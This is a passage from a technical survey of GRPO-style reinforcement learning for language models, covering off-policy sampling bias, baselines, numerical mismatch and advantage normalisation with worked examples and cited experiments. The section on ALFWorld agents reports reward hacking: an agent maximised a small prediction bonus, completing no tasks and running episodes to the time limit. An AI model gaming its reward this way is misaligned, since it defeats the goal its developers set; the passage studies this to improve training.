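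Pass@k can fall even when a model has not lost alternative solutions. Plyusov and colleagues trained models on mazes in which only one sequence of moves counted as correct, so there were no alternatives to lose. GRPO still lowered pass@k during training, presumably because progress on some mazes made the model worse at others. F-GRPO reduced this drop too.

Comparing correct solutions with one another gives more direct evidence. Lochab and colleagues' method, UCPO, keeps the total advantage of a group's correct answers but gives a larger share to the less probable ones. Under UCPO, an average of 21.5% of the mathematical expressions in a correct solution were absent from the model's other correct solutions, compared with 18.2% under GRPO. Across three models, pass@64 rose by 3.5 to 4.8 points, while pass@1 barely changed on two of them and fell by 2 points on the third.

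Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the task. Gai and colleagues found that a bonus for improbable answers improved results on Countdown, a number puzzle with many valid solutions, but hurt them on the MATH500 competition problems. A penalty on improbable answers had the opposite effects.

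## Samples that are reused or drawn from a different distribution

Under a constant reward, the average update is zero only if the samples come from the same policy that the update changes. Language-model training often breaks this condition. Developers exclude unlikely tokens from sampling, change the sampling temperature, train on responses from an older version of the model, or take several steps on one batch. Even when they do none of these things, the software that generates the responses may compute slightly different probabilities from the software that trains on them.

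### The policy copies its sampler

Let q be the distribution that generated the samples and π the policy being updated, and let every sample have the same weight w. The earlier calculation for a constant reward still applies, except that action a is now sampled with probability q(a). The expected change in a's logit becomes

q(a) · ηw(1 − π(a)) − (1 − q(a)) · ηwπ(a) = ηw(q(a) − π(a))

If every sampled action gets the same weight, the average update is zero when the sampling distribution q equals the policy π. When they differ, a positive weight raises the logits of actions that q samples more often than π would, and lowers the rest, until π matches q. Supervised training on examples drawn from q has the same average update. A constant negative weight pushes the policy away from q instead.

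The result is a bias rather than drift. The bias is proportional to the learning rate, so with small steps it outweighs the second-order effects of sampling noise.

### Excluding unlikely tokens

Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches p, and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. It prevents the model from writing very improbable tokens, which can spoil a long response. With p = 0.9 and three actions, it has this effect:

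| Action | Policy π | Sampler q | Expected logit change, in units of ηw |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.667 | +0.067 |
| B | 0.300 | 0.333 | +0.033 |
| C | 0.100 | 0 | −0.100 |

C's logit falls at every update, whichever of the other two actions the model samples. The fall is 0.1ηw at first and shrinks as C becomes rarer. Because no update uses a sample of C, nothing reverses the fall, and C would decline even if it deserved a higher reward than A and B.

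If the sampler reapplies the cutoff after each update, it eventually excludes B too, because A gains more than B as C declines and the ratio between them widens. On the expected path with ηw = 0.1, this happens after about 4,400 updates, when A reaches a probability of 0.9 and C has fallen to about 0.0013. The policy then converges on A, even though all three actions receive the same reward.

### Temperature and old responses

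The sampling temperature divides every logit before the softmax. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely to be sampled, and one above 1 makes the samples more varied. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) points out that any temperature other than 1 makes training off-policy, meaning that the samples no longer follow the policy being updated.

With a constant positive weight, low-temperature sampling trains the policy toward a sharper version of itself. In the example above, only A would gain probability at a temperature of 0.5. The next batch then comes from a sharper version of the new policy, so the policy keeps concentrating. High-temperature sampling spreads the policy out instead.

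Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SCOPE-RL*, observed this pattern while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO. They added 64 responses sampled at a different temperature, either all correct or all incorrect, to the usual 4,096 per update. Correct responses sampled at a high temperature raised entropy, while incorrect ones lowered it faster than GRPO alone did. At a low temperature, both effects reversed. The formula predicts all four directions, since changing the sign of the weight makes the model avoid samples it would otherwise imitate. It does not predict whether the change in entropy is useful. Adding incorrect low-temperature responses raised entropy, but the reward collapsed.

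If the responses come from an earlier policy q, such as the policy from 100 updates ago, a constant positive weight pushes the current policy back towards q. Actions that have become less likely since then gain probability, whether they are common or rare overall. Stale data therefore doesn't necessarily favour the most likely action, and it can slow both learning and the policy's concentration on a few actions.

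### What importance ratios can correct

The standard remedy is to multiply each sample's weight by its importance ratio, π(a)/q(a). An action that q samples twice as often as π would then counts half as much. In the average, the ratio replaces q with π:

Σ_a q(a) · (π(a)/q(a)) · w ∇ log π(a) = w Σ_a π(a) ∇ log π(a) = 0

The cancellation returns only if q gives some probability to every action that π can choose, a condition that *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) states explicitly. Top-p sampling violates this condition. In the example, A and B both have a ratio of 0.9, so the correction shrinks the expected push to (+0.06, +0.03, −0.09) times ηw but doesn't remove it, because no weight on A or B can replace the missing samples of C.

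*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical paper on a large open-weight language model, describes a different remedy. The training system records a mask of the tokens the sampler excluded at each step and applies it to the current policy when computing the update. In the example, the masked policy gives A and B probabilities of 0.667 and 0.333, the same as the sampler's. Their updates cancel, and C's logit does not change. The paper reports that using these masks with top-p sampling kept the model's language consistent during training, but it gives no measurements. The masks prevent the push against C but don't provide any information about whether C is a good action.

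Ratios also become unreliable for long responses, because the ratio for a whole response is the product of its tokens' ratios. Suppose the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.02. Over 10,000 tokens, the logarithm of the product has a standard deviation of 2. If it is normally distributed, a few responses dominate the update, and 1,000 weighted responses are about as informative as 18 equally weighted ones. However, Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) proved in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* that, within a broad class of updates and without a penalty for departing from a reference model, an update leaves the best policy unchanged only if its weights are whole-response ratios, up to a constant factor.

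Many systems accept some bias and either use a separate ratio for each token or cap the ratios. Le Roux and colleagues use a form that treats positive and negative examples differently. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off*, tested whether token-level ratios are accurate enough to control the direction of the bias. They added a REINFORCE term to GRPO, with uncentred rewards of 1 and 0, and varied the sampling temperature and the ratios' target distribution.

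| Samples drawn from | Weighted to imitate | Entropy during training |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy | Current policy | Collapsed |
| High-temperature policy | High-temperature policy | Controlled |
| Current policy | High-temperature policy | Controlled |
| High-temperature policy | Current policy | Collapsed |

Whether entropy was preserved depended on the distribution after weighting, as the formula implies. Varied samples did not preserve it once the ratios corrected for their higher frequency, but ordinary samples did when the ratios weighted them as if they had been drawn at a higher temperature.

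### Several steps on one batch

Action frequencies in a finite batch differ by chance from the policy's probabilities. Suppose A and B are equally likely and a batch of eight samples contains six of A and two of B, all with the same positive weight w. The average update over this batch is ηw times the difference between the batch's frequencies (0.75 and 0.25) and the policy's current probabilities (0.5 each). With ηw = 0.1, one step raises A's probability from 0.5 to 0.5125.

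When each batch is used for a single step, the random differences between batches average out. A second step on the same batch uses the same six samples of A, so it moves the policy further in the same direction. After 100 steps, A's probability is close to 0.75. Repeated steps train the policy to imitate the batch, and it stops changing only when its probabilities match the batch's frequencies.

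Repeated steps on the same batch do damage by amplifying chance variation in which actions were sampled. A batch of eight samples has a 43% chance of missing an action with a probability of 0.1, and if it does, repeated steps drive that action's probability towards zero. The most probable action gains nothing on average, because the batch's frequencies average to the old policy's probabilities.

Importance ratios do not solve this problem. They correct for the difference between the current policy and the old one, but the current policy now depends on which actions happened to be sampled in the batch. In the example, the objective with ratios is proportional to 1.5π(A) + 0.5π(B), which is highest when π(A) = 1. Enough steps would therefore raise the probability of A above its 75% share of the batch, which is one reason PPO adds clipping.

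In experiments on a model for judging search results, *LORE* (2025) found that strictly on-policy updates almost completely stopped the fall in entropy. This fits the view that reusing samples contributes to concentration. But without reuse the importance ratios are always 1, so clipping never acts, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of reuse from the effect of clipping.

### How the baseline controls imitation

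If all rewards are equal and the baseline equals that reward, every weight is zero. The policy then stays put whether the samples are truncated, stale or reused. When rewards differ, a baseline b gives this expected logit change:

ηq(a)(r(a) − J_q) + η(J_q − b)(q(a) − π(a))

where J_q is the average reward under the sampler. The left-hand term raises actions that earn more than the sampler's average. The right-hand term copies the sampler, with a strength that depends on the average weight, J_q − b. When the weights average zero, it disappears.

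When the samples come from a policy other than the current one, the baseline changes the expected update. A baseline below the sampling policy's average reward adds a push toward the sampled actions, and one above it adds a push away from them. Even an accurate estimate of the current policy's value can therefore be the wrong baseline. If the policy has improved since it generated the samples, that estimate is too high, so the weights are negative on average and the policy moves away from its older version.

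GRPO subtracts the average reward of the sampled group, which removes most of the copying term. This helps explain why Wang and colleagues also found that changing the temperature for all of GRPO's samples, correct and incorrect alike, only slightly changed the path of entropy, which fell in every case.

Even when the weights average zero, training on old samples can give a different result from training on fresh ones. Suppose an old policy sampled A, B and C with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, and their rewards are 0.8, 1 and 0. If the baseline is the old policy's average reward, J_q = 0.5, each update raises A's logit by 0.15η on average and B's by only 0.05η. These rates stay the same as long as the samples come from the old policy, so the new policy converges on A although B earns more. With fresh samples, A's advantage would shrink as the policy improved and eventually become negative.

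Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, worked out where the expected update ends for any baseline and a fixed sampler. Applied to this example, their theorem gives the following policies:

| Baseline | A | B | C | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.78 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.84 |
| 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.82 |
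| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |

A lower baseline keeps more actions available. Once the baseline reaches the sampler's average reward, the policy generally converges to a single action. In a simulation with 100 actions, the number of surviving actions dropped suddenly to one at that point. Updating the sampler to match the final policy, as training runs do periodically, could not then recover better actions that had disappeared.

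### Deliberately lowering the baseline

Arnal and colleagues then trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on competition mathematics, with rewards of +1 and −1. They updated the sampler only every 250 training steps, so most responses came from a noticeably older policy. All seven runs that used the group's average reward as the baseline collapsed, while seven runs with a baseline just 0.1 lower trained more stably. Experiments with a three-billion-parameter Qwen model showed the same dependence on the baseline.

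Here, the bias towards the sampler was useful because it pulled the model back towards an earlier version of itself, more strongly the further the model had moved. Cao and colleagues show that lowering the group-average baseline by δ adds exactly δ times a supervised update that trains the model to imitate the sampler. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) gives a similar interpretation. For a version that penalizes departures from a reference model, Cao and colleagues also proved that lowering the baseline protects against overestimating the value of responses that are rare in the data. In their guarantee, δ shrinks as the amount of data grows.

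The benefit is less consistent in an independent comparison. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) reports that, with stale rollouts, the lowered baseline averaged 48.4 across seven mathematics benchmarks and GRPO averaged 46.4. The lowered baseline scored higher on four benchmarks, including MATH500 by nine points, but lower on AMC23, AIME24 and AIME25, the three drawn from recent competitions.

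Discarding some stale responses can also shift the average weight. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes a rule that drops a response if its weight is negative and the current policy has moved too far from the one that sampled it. The developers reasoned that a model learns most from its own mistakes and that very stale failures can mislead it. They observed better stability in some training settings. But if a group has weights of +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, and the rule drops one of the negative responses, the remaining weights add up to +0.5 and the update partly imitates the sampler.

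*CARM* (2026) compared dropping only negative stale responses with dropping all stale responses, using Qwen3.5-9B and the same threshold for both. Dropping all of them scored 75.6% on three years of AIME problems and 50.6% on a programming benchmark, compared with 60.3% and 42.2% for dropping only the negative ones. Imitation of stale successes may explain part of the difference, though the comparison does not isolate it. The result need not contradict the benefit of a lower baseline, because a lower baseline adds a small, fixed amount of imitation, while dropping only failures adds more as the samples become more stale.

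### Numerical mismatch between sampling and training

Samples can be off-policy even when the sampler has the latest weights. Training systems usually generate text with one program, built for speed, and compute gradients with another. The two programs round differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Unlike top-p sampling, rounding normally leaves every token some chance of being sampled, so importance ratios can in principle correct the difference.

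*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traced much of this mismatch to BF16, the usual 16-bit number format. The smallest number above 1 that BF16 can represent is about 1.0078, compared with 1.0010 in FP16, an older format that covers a narrower range. Switching to FP16 made the mismatch over whole responses about 24 times smaller.

They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics questions that it initially answered correctly between 20% and 80% of the time. A sound algorithm should be able to reach almost 100% accuracy on these questions. In BF16, GRPO peaked at 73% in one software framework and 84% in another before collapsing. Token-level importance ratios delayed the collapse and raised the peaks to 82% and 88%. Using one ratio for each whole response and discarding extreme cases prevented the collapse, but learning was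 slower and accuracy reached only 95%. In FP16, a plain policy gradient with importance ratios reached 99%.

A further test suggests that the mismatch, rather than imprecise training, causes the collapses. When Qi and colleagues trained in BF16 but generated the responses in 32-bit precision, the run was stable, although generation took almost three times as long. However, these collapses are not clear examples of a policy copying its sampler, because GRPO's centred weights remove most of the push towards copying, and the mismatch also distorts the part of the update that depends on reward.

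Hugging Face's *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL* (2026) reproduced the failure by rewarding a small model for shorter responses, a task with an obvious solution. With 32-bit training, BF16 generation and a low learning rate, the model did not learn the task within 100 steps. It did when training and generation both used 32-bit precision. The trainer's and generator's log-probabilities typically differed by 0.076, enough to change an importance ratio by about 8%. Hugging Face attributes the failure to clipping triggered by these rounding errors.

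Programs that call tools over many turns can introduce a larger mismatch. *RTPO* (2026) describes systems that shorten the conversation history before the model generates its next response but compute the training probabilities from the full history. The resulting bias grows in later turns, as the shortened history omits more of the earlier conversation.

Some collapses have other causes. In one run from *ScienceIDE* (2026), a project that trained agents on scientific software, the reward fell while the effective sample size stayed between 95% and 98% of its maximum. The effective sample size drops when a few samples dominate the importance weights. The correlation between the two programs' log-probabilities rose from 0.938 to 0.955 as the run collapsed.

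## Advantage normalisation

How strongly a policy copies its sampler depends on the average weight of the samples. Most training code controls that average by normalising the advantages. "Normalisation" can mean any of four operations, each with a different effect on the expected update.

| Operation | Calculation | Expected update with fresh samples |
|---|---|---|
| Batch centring | Subtract the mean reward of the whole batch | Almost unchanged |
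| Group centring | Subtract the mean reward of the prompt's own rollouts | Multiplied by 1 − 1/G |
| Standard-deviation scaling | Divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards | Changes how much each prompt counts; can also change the direction if rewards take more than two values |
| Length averaging | Divide each token's weight by the length of its response | Favours short successes over long ones, and long failures over short ones |

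The original GRPO uses all of these except batch centring.

### Centring over a batch

Suppose a model always solves half the prompts in a batch and never solves the other half. With rewards of 1 and 0, the batch mean is 0.5. Every response to a solved prompt then gets a positive weight (+0.5), as it would with no baseline, and every response to an unsolved prompt gets −0.5.

With fresh samples this adds no bias, because weighting every response to a prompt by the same constant gives an expected update of zero. The batch mean includes each response's own reward, but in a batch of 2,048 rollouts this shrinks the expected update by only one part in 2,048.

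Individual updates still change the policy. On a solved prompt, the policy can drift between correct solutions, as in positive-only training. If the samples are reused or truncated, the weight of +0.5 also trains the policy to copy them. The average weight over the whole batch is zero, so monitoring that average would not reveal the problem.

### Centring within a group

If the model always or never solves a prompt, every reward equals the group's mean, so group centring gives each response a weight of zero.

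The group mean includes the reward of the response being weighted, so it is not strictly independent of the sampled action, as Williams's theorem requires. The effect is harmless. If r̄₋ⱼ is the mean reward of the other G − 1 responses, then

r_j − r̄ = (1 − 1/G)(r_j − r̄₋ⱼ)

The mean reward of the other responses in a group is a valid baseline. *GradAlign* (Yang, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to show that including a response in its own group mean only scales the expected update by 1 − 1/G, where G is the number of responses in the group. This factor is the same for every response in the group, and equals 0.94 for 16 responses and 0.5 for two.

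The rewards in a group are often all equal. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes testing candidate mathematics problems with 16 rollouts each. A seven-billion-parameter model failed every attempt on 21.4% of the problems and succeeded every time on 32.4%. Those groups would have provided no learning signal for GRPO, and the developers removed the problems from the training set.

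In *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026), Yang, Wang and colleagues tested the effect of giving such groups a positive weight instead of zero. They trained two Qwen3 models on problems that the untrained model had solved in all eight attempts. In some runs, they added artificial rewards of 0 to the group before computing its mean and standard deviation, which gave every correct response the same positive weight. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks.

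| Training | Weight in a fully solved group | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 28.2 | 35.8 |
| GRPO | 0 | 28.9 | 38.7 |
| One added zero | +0.33 | | 36.6 |
| Two added zeros | +0.47 | 29.2 | 32.9 |
| Three added zeros | +0.58 | 30.7 | 35.9 |
| Eight added zeros | +0.97 | | 32.4 |

The larger model did worse than with ordinary GRPO at every setting, and twice ended below its untrained score. The smaller model improved slightly. Ordinary GRPO could improve a model only through groups that contained a mistake, and the constant weights added drift unrelated to answer quality. Such drift can help or harm a particular model, which fits these mixed results, but the experiment does not separate its effects from those of reusing samples.

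Discarding unanimous groups introduces a subtler distortion. Suppose a model solves a prompt 90% of the time and samples eight rollouts. The true advantage of a correct response is 0.1, but its average centred weight is 0.17 in groups that contain at least one mistake. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that correct answers to very easy prompts are overvalued in this way, and that dividing by the standard deviation does not remove the bias. With 0/1 rewards, the expected direction of the update is still correct, because the discarded groups would have contributed nothing. Replacing them with mixed groups only increases the prompt's weight in the update.

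### Dividing by the standard deviation

For rewards of 1 and 0, the group's composition determines the weights completely. Let p̂ be the share of successes in the group. The mean reward is then p̂ and the standard deviation is √(p̂(1 − p̂)), so a success gets the weight

(1 − p̂) / √(p̂(1 − p̂)) = √((1 − p̂)/p̂)

and a failure gets −√(p̂/(1 − p̂)). The table compares these weights with those from centring alone, for groups of 16.

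| Successes | Success, centred | Failure, centred | Success, divided | Failure, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.94 | −0.06 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +0.75 | −0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +0.50 | −0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 12 | +0.25 | −0.75 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 15 | +0.06 | −0.94 | +0.26 | −3.87 |

A lone success gets 3.87 times the weight of a success in an evenly split group. Centring alone makes the ratio 1.88, and dividing by the standard deviation accounts for the rest.

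These large weights do not create a preference when rewards are random. Suppose four responses get random rewards and exactly one earns 1. The rewarded response gets a weight of +1.73 and the other three get −0.58 each. Each response was equally likely to be the rewarded one, so its average weight is (1.73 − 3 × 0.58)/4, which is zero up to rounding. More generally, if rewards are independent of the responses, any weight computed from the rewards alone is also independent of the responses. The expected update is then the average weight times the expected score, which is zero.

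At a given learning rate, dividing by the standard deviation makes the policy's random movement larger, because it multiplies every weight by 2.3 in the group of four and by 4.1 in a group of 16 with one success.

Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* that multiplying all rewards by a constant leaves the updates of AdamW, a widely used variant of the Adam optimiser, unchanged. The proof assumes no penalty for departing from a reference model and a negligible stabilising constant in the optimiser. Under these assumptions, a common factor such as 1 − 1/G has no effect, but standard-deviation scaling still matters because it uses a different factor for each prompt.

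### Which prompts count for more

With 0/1 rewards, the division does not change the expected direction of the update for a single prompt. Let p be the model's true success rate. The average score of a successful response is ∇p/p, and the average for a failed response is −∇p/(1 − p). Successes get a positive weight and failures a negative one, so both move the parameters along ∇p on average. This holds for any number of successes in a mixed group, so the average over groups also points along ∇p. *GradAlign* contains a full proof.

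Dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation changes the objective across prompts. Centring alone gives the gradient ∇p of each prompt's accuracy p the same weight, so training raises average accuracy. With very large groups, dividing by the standard deviation multiplies each ∇p by 1/√(p(1 − p)). This factor is the derivative of 2 arcsin √p, so *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes the result as training on 2 arcsin √p instead of p.

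The factor is 2 for a prompt the model solves half the time and about 10 for one it solves 99% of the time. Real groups are too small to produce the full difference. With 16 rollouts, 85% of the easier prompt's groups contain no failures and contribute nothing, so the ratio between the two factors is effectively about 1.9 instead of 5.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, call this a question-level difficulty bias because it gives very easy and very hard questions more weight. They note that reinforcement learning systems commonly normalise advantages over an entire batch, which avoids the bias by dividing every question's advantages by the same number.

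### Rewards with more than two values

When rewards can take more than two values, division can change the expected direction even for a single prompt. *GradAlign* gives a counterexample with three equally likely actions, which earn 0, 1 and 3. The average reward is 4/3, so the exact gradient with respect to the three logits is

(−4, −1, 5)/9

Now suppose the model samples two actions at a time and divides by their standard deviation. The better action gets +1 and the worse one −1, whether their rewards differ by 1 or by 3. The expected update becomes

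(−2, 0, 2)/9

The middle action earns less than average and should become less likely, but its logit does not change on average. It earns more than the worst action as often as it earns less than the best one, and the division removes information about the size of each difference.

A slightly different policy reverses the direction of the update. If the worst action has a probability of 0.4 and the other two have 0.3 each, the average reward is 1.2, and the middle action's logit should still fall. However, the middle action is now compared with the worst action more often than with the best, so its expected logit change is 0.3 × (0.4 − 0.3) = +0.03, whereas the exact gradient gives −0.06. The estimator is therefore biased, since it raises the logit of a below-average action on average. This bias depends on the rewards of the competing actions and how often they are sampled, so it does not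 simply favour common actions.

Larger groups retain some information about the size of the differences, but the distortion does not shrink steadily as groups grow. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) examines a reward with a variety bonus, under which two answers should both keep some probability. For groups of four, dividing by the standard deviation moved the predicted end point from 0.875 to 0.686, and a trained nine-billion-parameter model ended at 0.695. For groups of eight, it moved the prediction from 0.792 to 0.713, and the trained model ended at 0.717.

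### Tiny differences among failures

Dividing by the standard deviation can also make a negligible reward as influential as success. If four rollouts all fail but one receives a bonus of 0.001, that rollout gets a weight of +1.73, the same as if it had been the only one to succeed. Making the bonus smaller doesn't help. If each rollout's reward is λs_i, where s_i is its bonus before scaling, the centred reward and the standard deviation are both proportional to λ, which cancels. The bonus loses influence only when it is as small as the constant that the code adds to avoid dividing by zero, or when another difference between the rewards dominates.

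*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) tested this with language-model agents in ALFWorld, a text-based game of household tasks. The agent received a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure. At each step, it also predicted what it would observe next and received 0.1 times the change in its prediction accuracy. These bonuses could add at most 0.1 to an episode's total reward.

In groups where every attempt failed, the advantages reached magnitudes of 5 to 9, compared with about 0.1 without the division. Such large values were possible because the software normalised up to 200 steps together instead of four whole episodes. Wang also ran the experiment with bonus coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The advantages were similar across all three, and every run collapsed to a success rate of 1% or less.

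The table gives the success rates of the four-billion-parameter model near the end of training.

| Bonus | Advantage calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Centred and divided | 49.5% |
| None | Centred only | 52.6% |
| Prediction | Centred and divided | 1.0% |
| Prediction | Centred only | 51.6% |
| Prediction | Centred and divided, all-fail groups dropped | 39.6% |
| Random | Centred and divided | 23.4% |

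In the run with the prediction bonus and full normalisation, the agent ended up predicting perfectly but completing no tasks. It continued each episode until the time limit, in situations where it always knew what it would see next. Removing only the division restored success to the level of the runs without a bonus. Most of these figures come from single runs, but the difference between 1% and 51.6% is far larger than the typical variation between evaluations.

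The agent could learn to increase the prediction bonus, and the division magnified this small incentive until it dominated the task. The random bonus had the same variance, but the agent could not influence it. It lowered success by 26 points without causing a complete collapse, so amplified noise can damage training even though it favours no particular direction.

### Lucky guesses

In *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) argue that the large weight on rare successes teaches a model to guess. A random guess on a four-option multiple-choice question is correct a quarter of the time. If only one of 16 responses is correct, GRPO gives it a weight of 3.87, whether the model reasoned its way to the answer or picked it by chance. The researchers call the part of this weight that comes from guessing "spurious advantage".

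Penalties for wrong guesses reduce the effect of this weight on the average update. Suppose a quarter of a group's responses are correct. A guess that succeeds equally often gets an advantage of +1.73 a quarter of the time and −0.58 the rest of the time, which averages to zero. Guessing is reinforced on average only if it succeeds more often than the model's other responses, in which case it also earns a higher average reward.

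SignBalance replaces GRPO's weights to remove their dependence on rarity. Every success gets the same weight, and the failures in a group share an equal total penalty. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on about 7,500 problems from MATH with 16 rollouts each, changing only the advantage calculation. SAT-Math and AQuA are multiple-choice tests, and the average covers eight benchmarks.

| Training | MATH-500 | SAT-Math | AQuA | Average |
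|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.4 | 59.4 | 31.9 | 33.0 |
| GRPO | 56.6 | 65.6 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| Dr. GRPO | 55.6 | 68.8 | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| DAPO | 55.4 | 71.9 | 36.2 | 36.3 |
| SignBalance | 53.6 | 71.9 | 35.4 | 36.6 |

SignBalance improved the multiple-choice scores and lowered the MATH-500 score, as the guessing explanation predicts. With a three-billion-parameter model, SignBalance averaged 43.8 on a different set of benchmarks, compared with 42.8 for GRPO.

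The other rows make it unlikely that standard-deviation scaling caused the weak results. Dr. GRPO, Liu and colleagues' variant, omits this scaling and had the same average as GRPO, while DAPO keeps it and nearly matched SignBalance.

SignBalance also changes how much weight each question gets. A group with one success out of 16 has 0.48 times the total positive weight of an evenly split group under GRPO, but only 0.13 times under SignBalance. With 15 successes, the ratio is still 0.48 under GRPO but rises to 1.88 under SignBalance. SignBalance therefore shifts learning from hard questions to easy ones, which could explain the gain even if guessing plays no role.

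By the researchers' count, 55.95% of the problems in the training set have answers of a limited type that a model could guess, such as small integers or simple fractions. But about two-fifths of those answers are integers between −100 and 100 that fall outside −10 to 10, and they estimate that a random guess has only a 0.5% chance of matching one of these.

### Unreliable labels

A rare success is also less trustworthy when the model generates its own reference answers. In test-time reinforcement learning, the model answers each question many times and treats the most frequent answer as correct. If the most frequent answer appears in only 8 of 64 responses, it is probably unreliable, yet standard-deviation scaling gives each response that agrees with it a weight of 2.65, compared with 0.58 when 48 of 64 responses agree.

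In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2026) replaced these weights with +1 for agreement and −1 for disagreement. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, accuracy rose from 15.8% to 20.6% on AIME 2024 and from 73.0% to 75.0% on MATH-500.

This comparison removed group centring as well as the division. Weights of +1 and −1 amount to a fixed baseline of 0.5 for every question, so their average is negative when fewer than half the responses agree. The gain may come from smaller weights on doubtful answers, this negative average, or both.

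Yu and colleagues also tested the fixed weights after removing responses with intermediate frequencies and limiting agreeing responses to half of each group. In these tests, switching to fixed weights raised the score or left it unchanged in eight of nine combinations of model and benchmark, but most gains were below one point. The largest gains were about three points, for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B on AIME and for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH-500. The AIME results are especially uncertain because the test is small.

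### Standard-deviation scaling as an adaptive step size

Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue for the division in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*. They point out that the best step size depends on curvature, or how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. A step that is safe where the gradient changes slowly can overshoot where it changes quickly.

The curvature of a prompt's success rate p is provably at most a constant times p(1 − p), the variance of its reward. A prompt that the model almost always or almost never solves therefore has low curvature, which allows a larger step. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the step larger for these prompts. On this view, the difficulty bias that Liu and colleagues criticise is an adaptive learning rate.

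Under certain assumptions, the division also gives a better bound on the speed of convergence. The bound improves by a factor of 2.5 times the average standard deviation, so there is a gain only when that average is below 0.4. A single prompt meets this condition when its success rate is below 20% or above 80%. The theorem assumes that

- each question has exactly one correct response;
- updates for different questions do not interfere with one another;
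- the program follows the exact gradient for each question it draws.

The last assumption excludes sampling noise, so the theorem does not cover chance effects in small groups. It also covers only 0/1 rewards, for which the division preserves each prompt's expected direction. It gives no guarantee for a run such as Wang's, where a small bonus provides most of the variance in a group.

In experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on two sets of mathematics problems, normalising each prompt separately beat both no normalisation and a single scale for all prompts. The gain appeared in the middle of training, when the prompts' variances differed most. With a seven-billion-parameter model, the three methods were statistically indistinguishable. This and the similar averages of GRPO and Dr. GRPO in the guessing experiments suggest that the division usually matters little for 0/1 rewards on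 mathematics. The clear damage occurred when the reward differences came from small bonuses or doubtful labels.

### Averaging over response length

GRPO calculates one advantage for a whole response and then averages over the response's tokens. Each token's weight is therefore the advantage divided by the response length. Suppose two rollouts begin with the same token. One is correct, has an advantage of +1 and is 100 tokens long. The other is wrong, has an advantage of −1 and is 400 tokens long. Leaving aside the common factor 1/G, the shared opening token gets a net weight of

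1/100 − 1/400 = +0.0075

Without length averaging, the weight is 1 − 1 = 0. The opening token appeared in both the success and the failure, so this group provides no evidence for or against it, but length averaging still raises the token's probability.

Fontana and colleagues derived the general rule that the update to a shared opening is proportional to the sum of the advantages, each multiplied by its response's weighting factor. If all rollouts share the opening and the factors are equal, the sum is zero because the advantages are centred. Their survey of GRPO variants shows which ones keep this property. The last column applies each variant's length rule to the example, with advantages of +1 and −1.

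| Method | Divides by standard deviation | Divides each token by | Net weight on the shared token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Yes | Length of its response | +0.0075 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2's GRPO | No | Length of its response | +0.0075 |
| DAPO | Yes | Total tokens in the group | 0 |
| Dr. GRPO | No | Nothing | 0 |

The effect on a shared opening resembles that of a missing baseline. If correct responses tend to be shorter than wrong ones, the weights are positive on average, so each update tends to reinforce whichever opening the model sampled. With fresh samples, this does not favour common openings in expectation. If two openings lead to the same mix of short successes and long failures, sampling either one tends to lower the probability of the other, and the expected changes cancel. The policy can still drift towards one of them, and if the training code reuses the batch, it can learn to copy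 the sampled openings. If the rewards are random, the weights average zero at any length.

For whole responses, however, length averaging does bias the expected update. Suppose a model gives four equally likely answers, a short and a long correct one and a short and a long wrong one, of 100 and 400 tokens. With advantages of +1 and −1, the weights per token are as follows:

| Answer | Weight per token |
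|---|---|
| Correct, 100 tokens | +0.0100 |
| Correct, 400 tokens | +0.0025 |
| Wrong, 400 tokens | −0.0025 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −0.0100 |

If each answer has its own logit, the short correct answer's logit rises four times as much as the long correct answer's, although both earn the same reward. The long wrong answer's logit falls only a quarter as much as the short wrong answer's. A model that often fails can therefore learn to give longer wrong answers.

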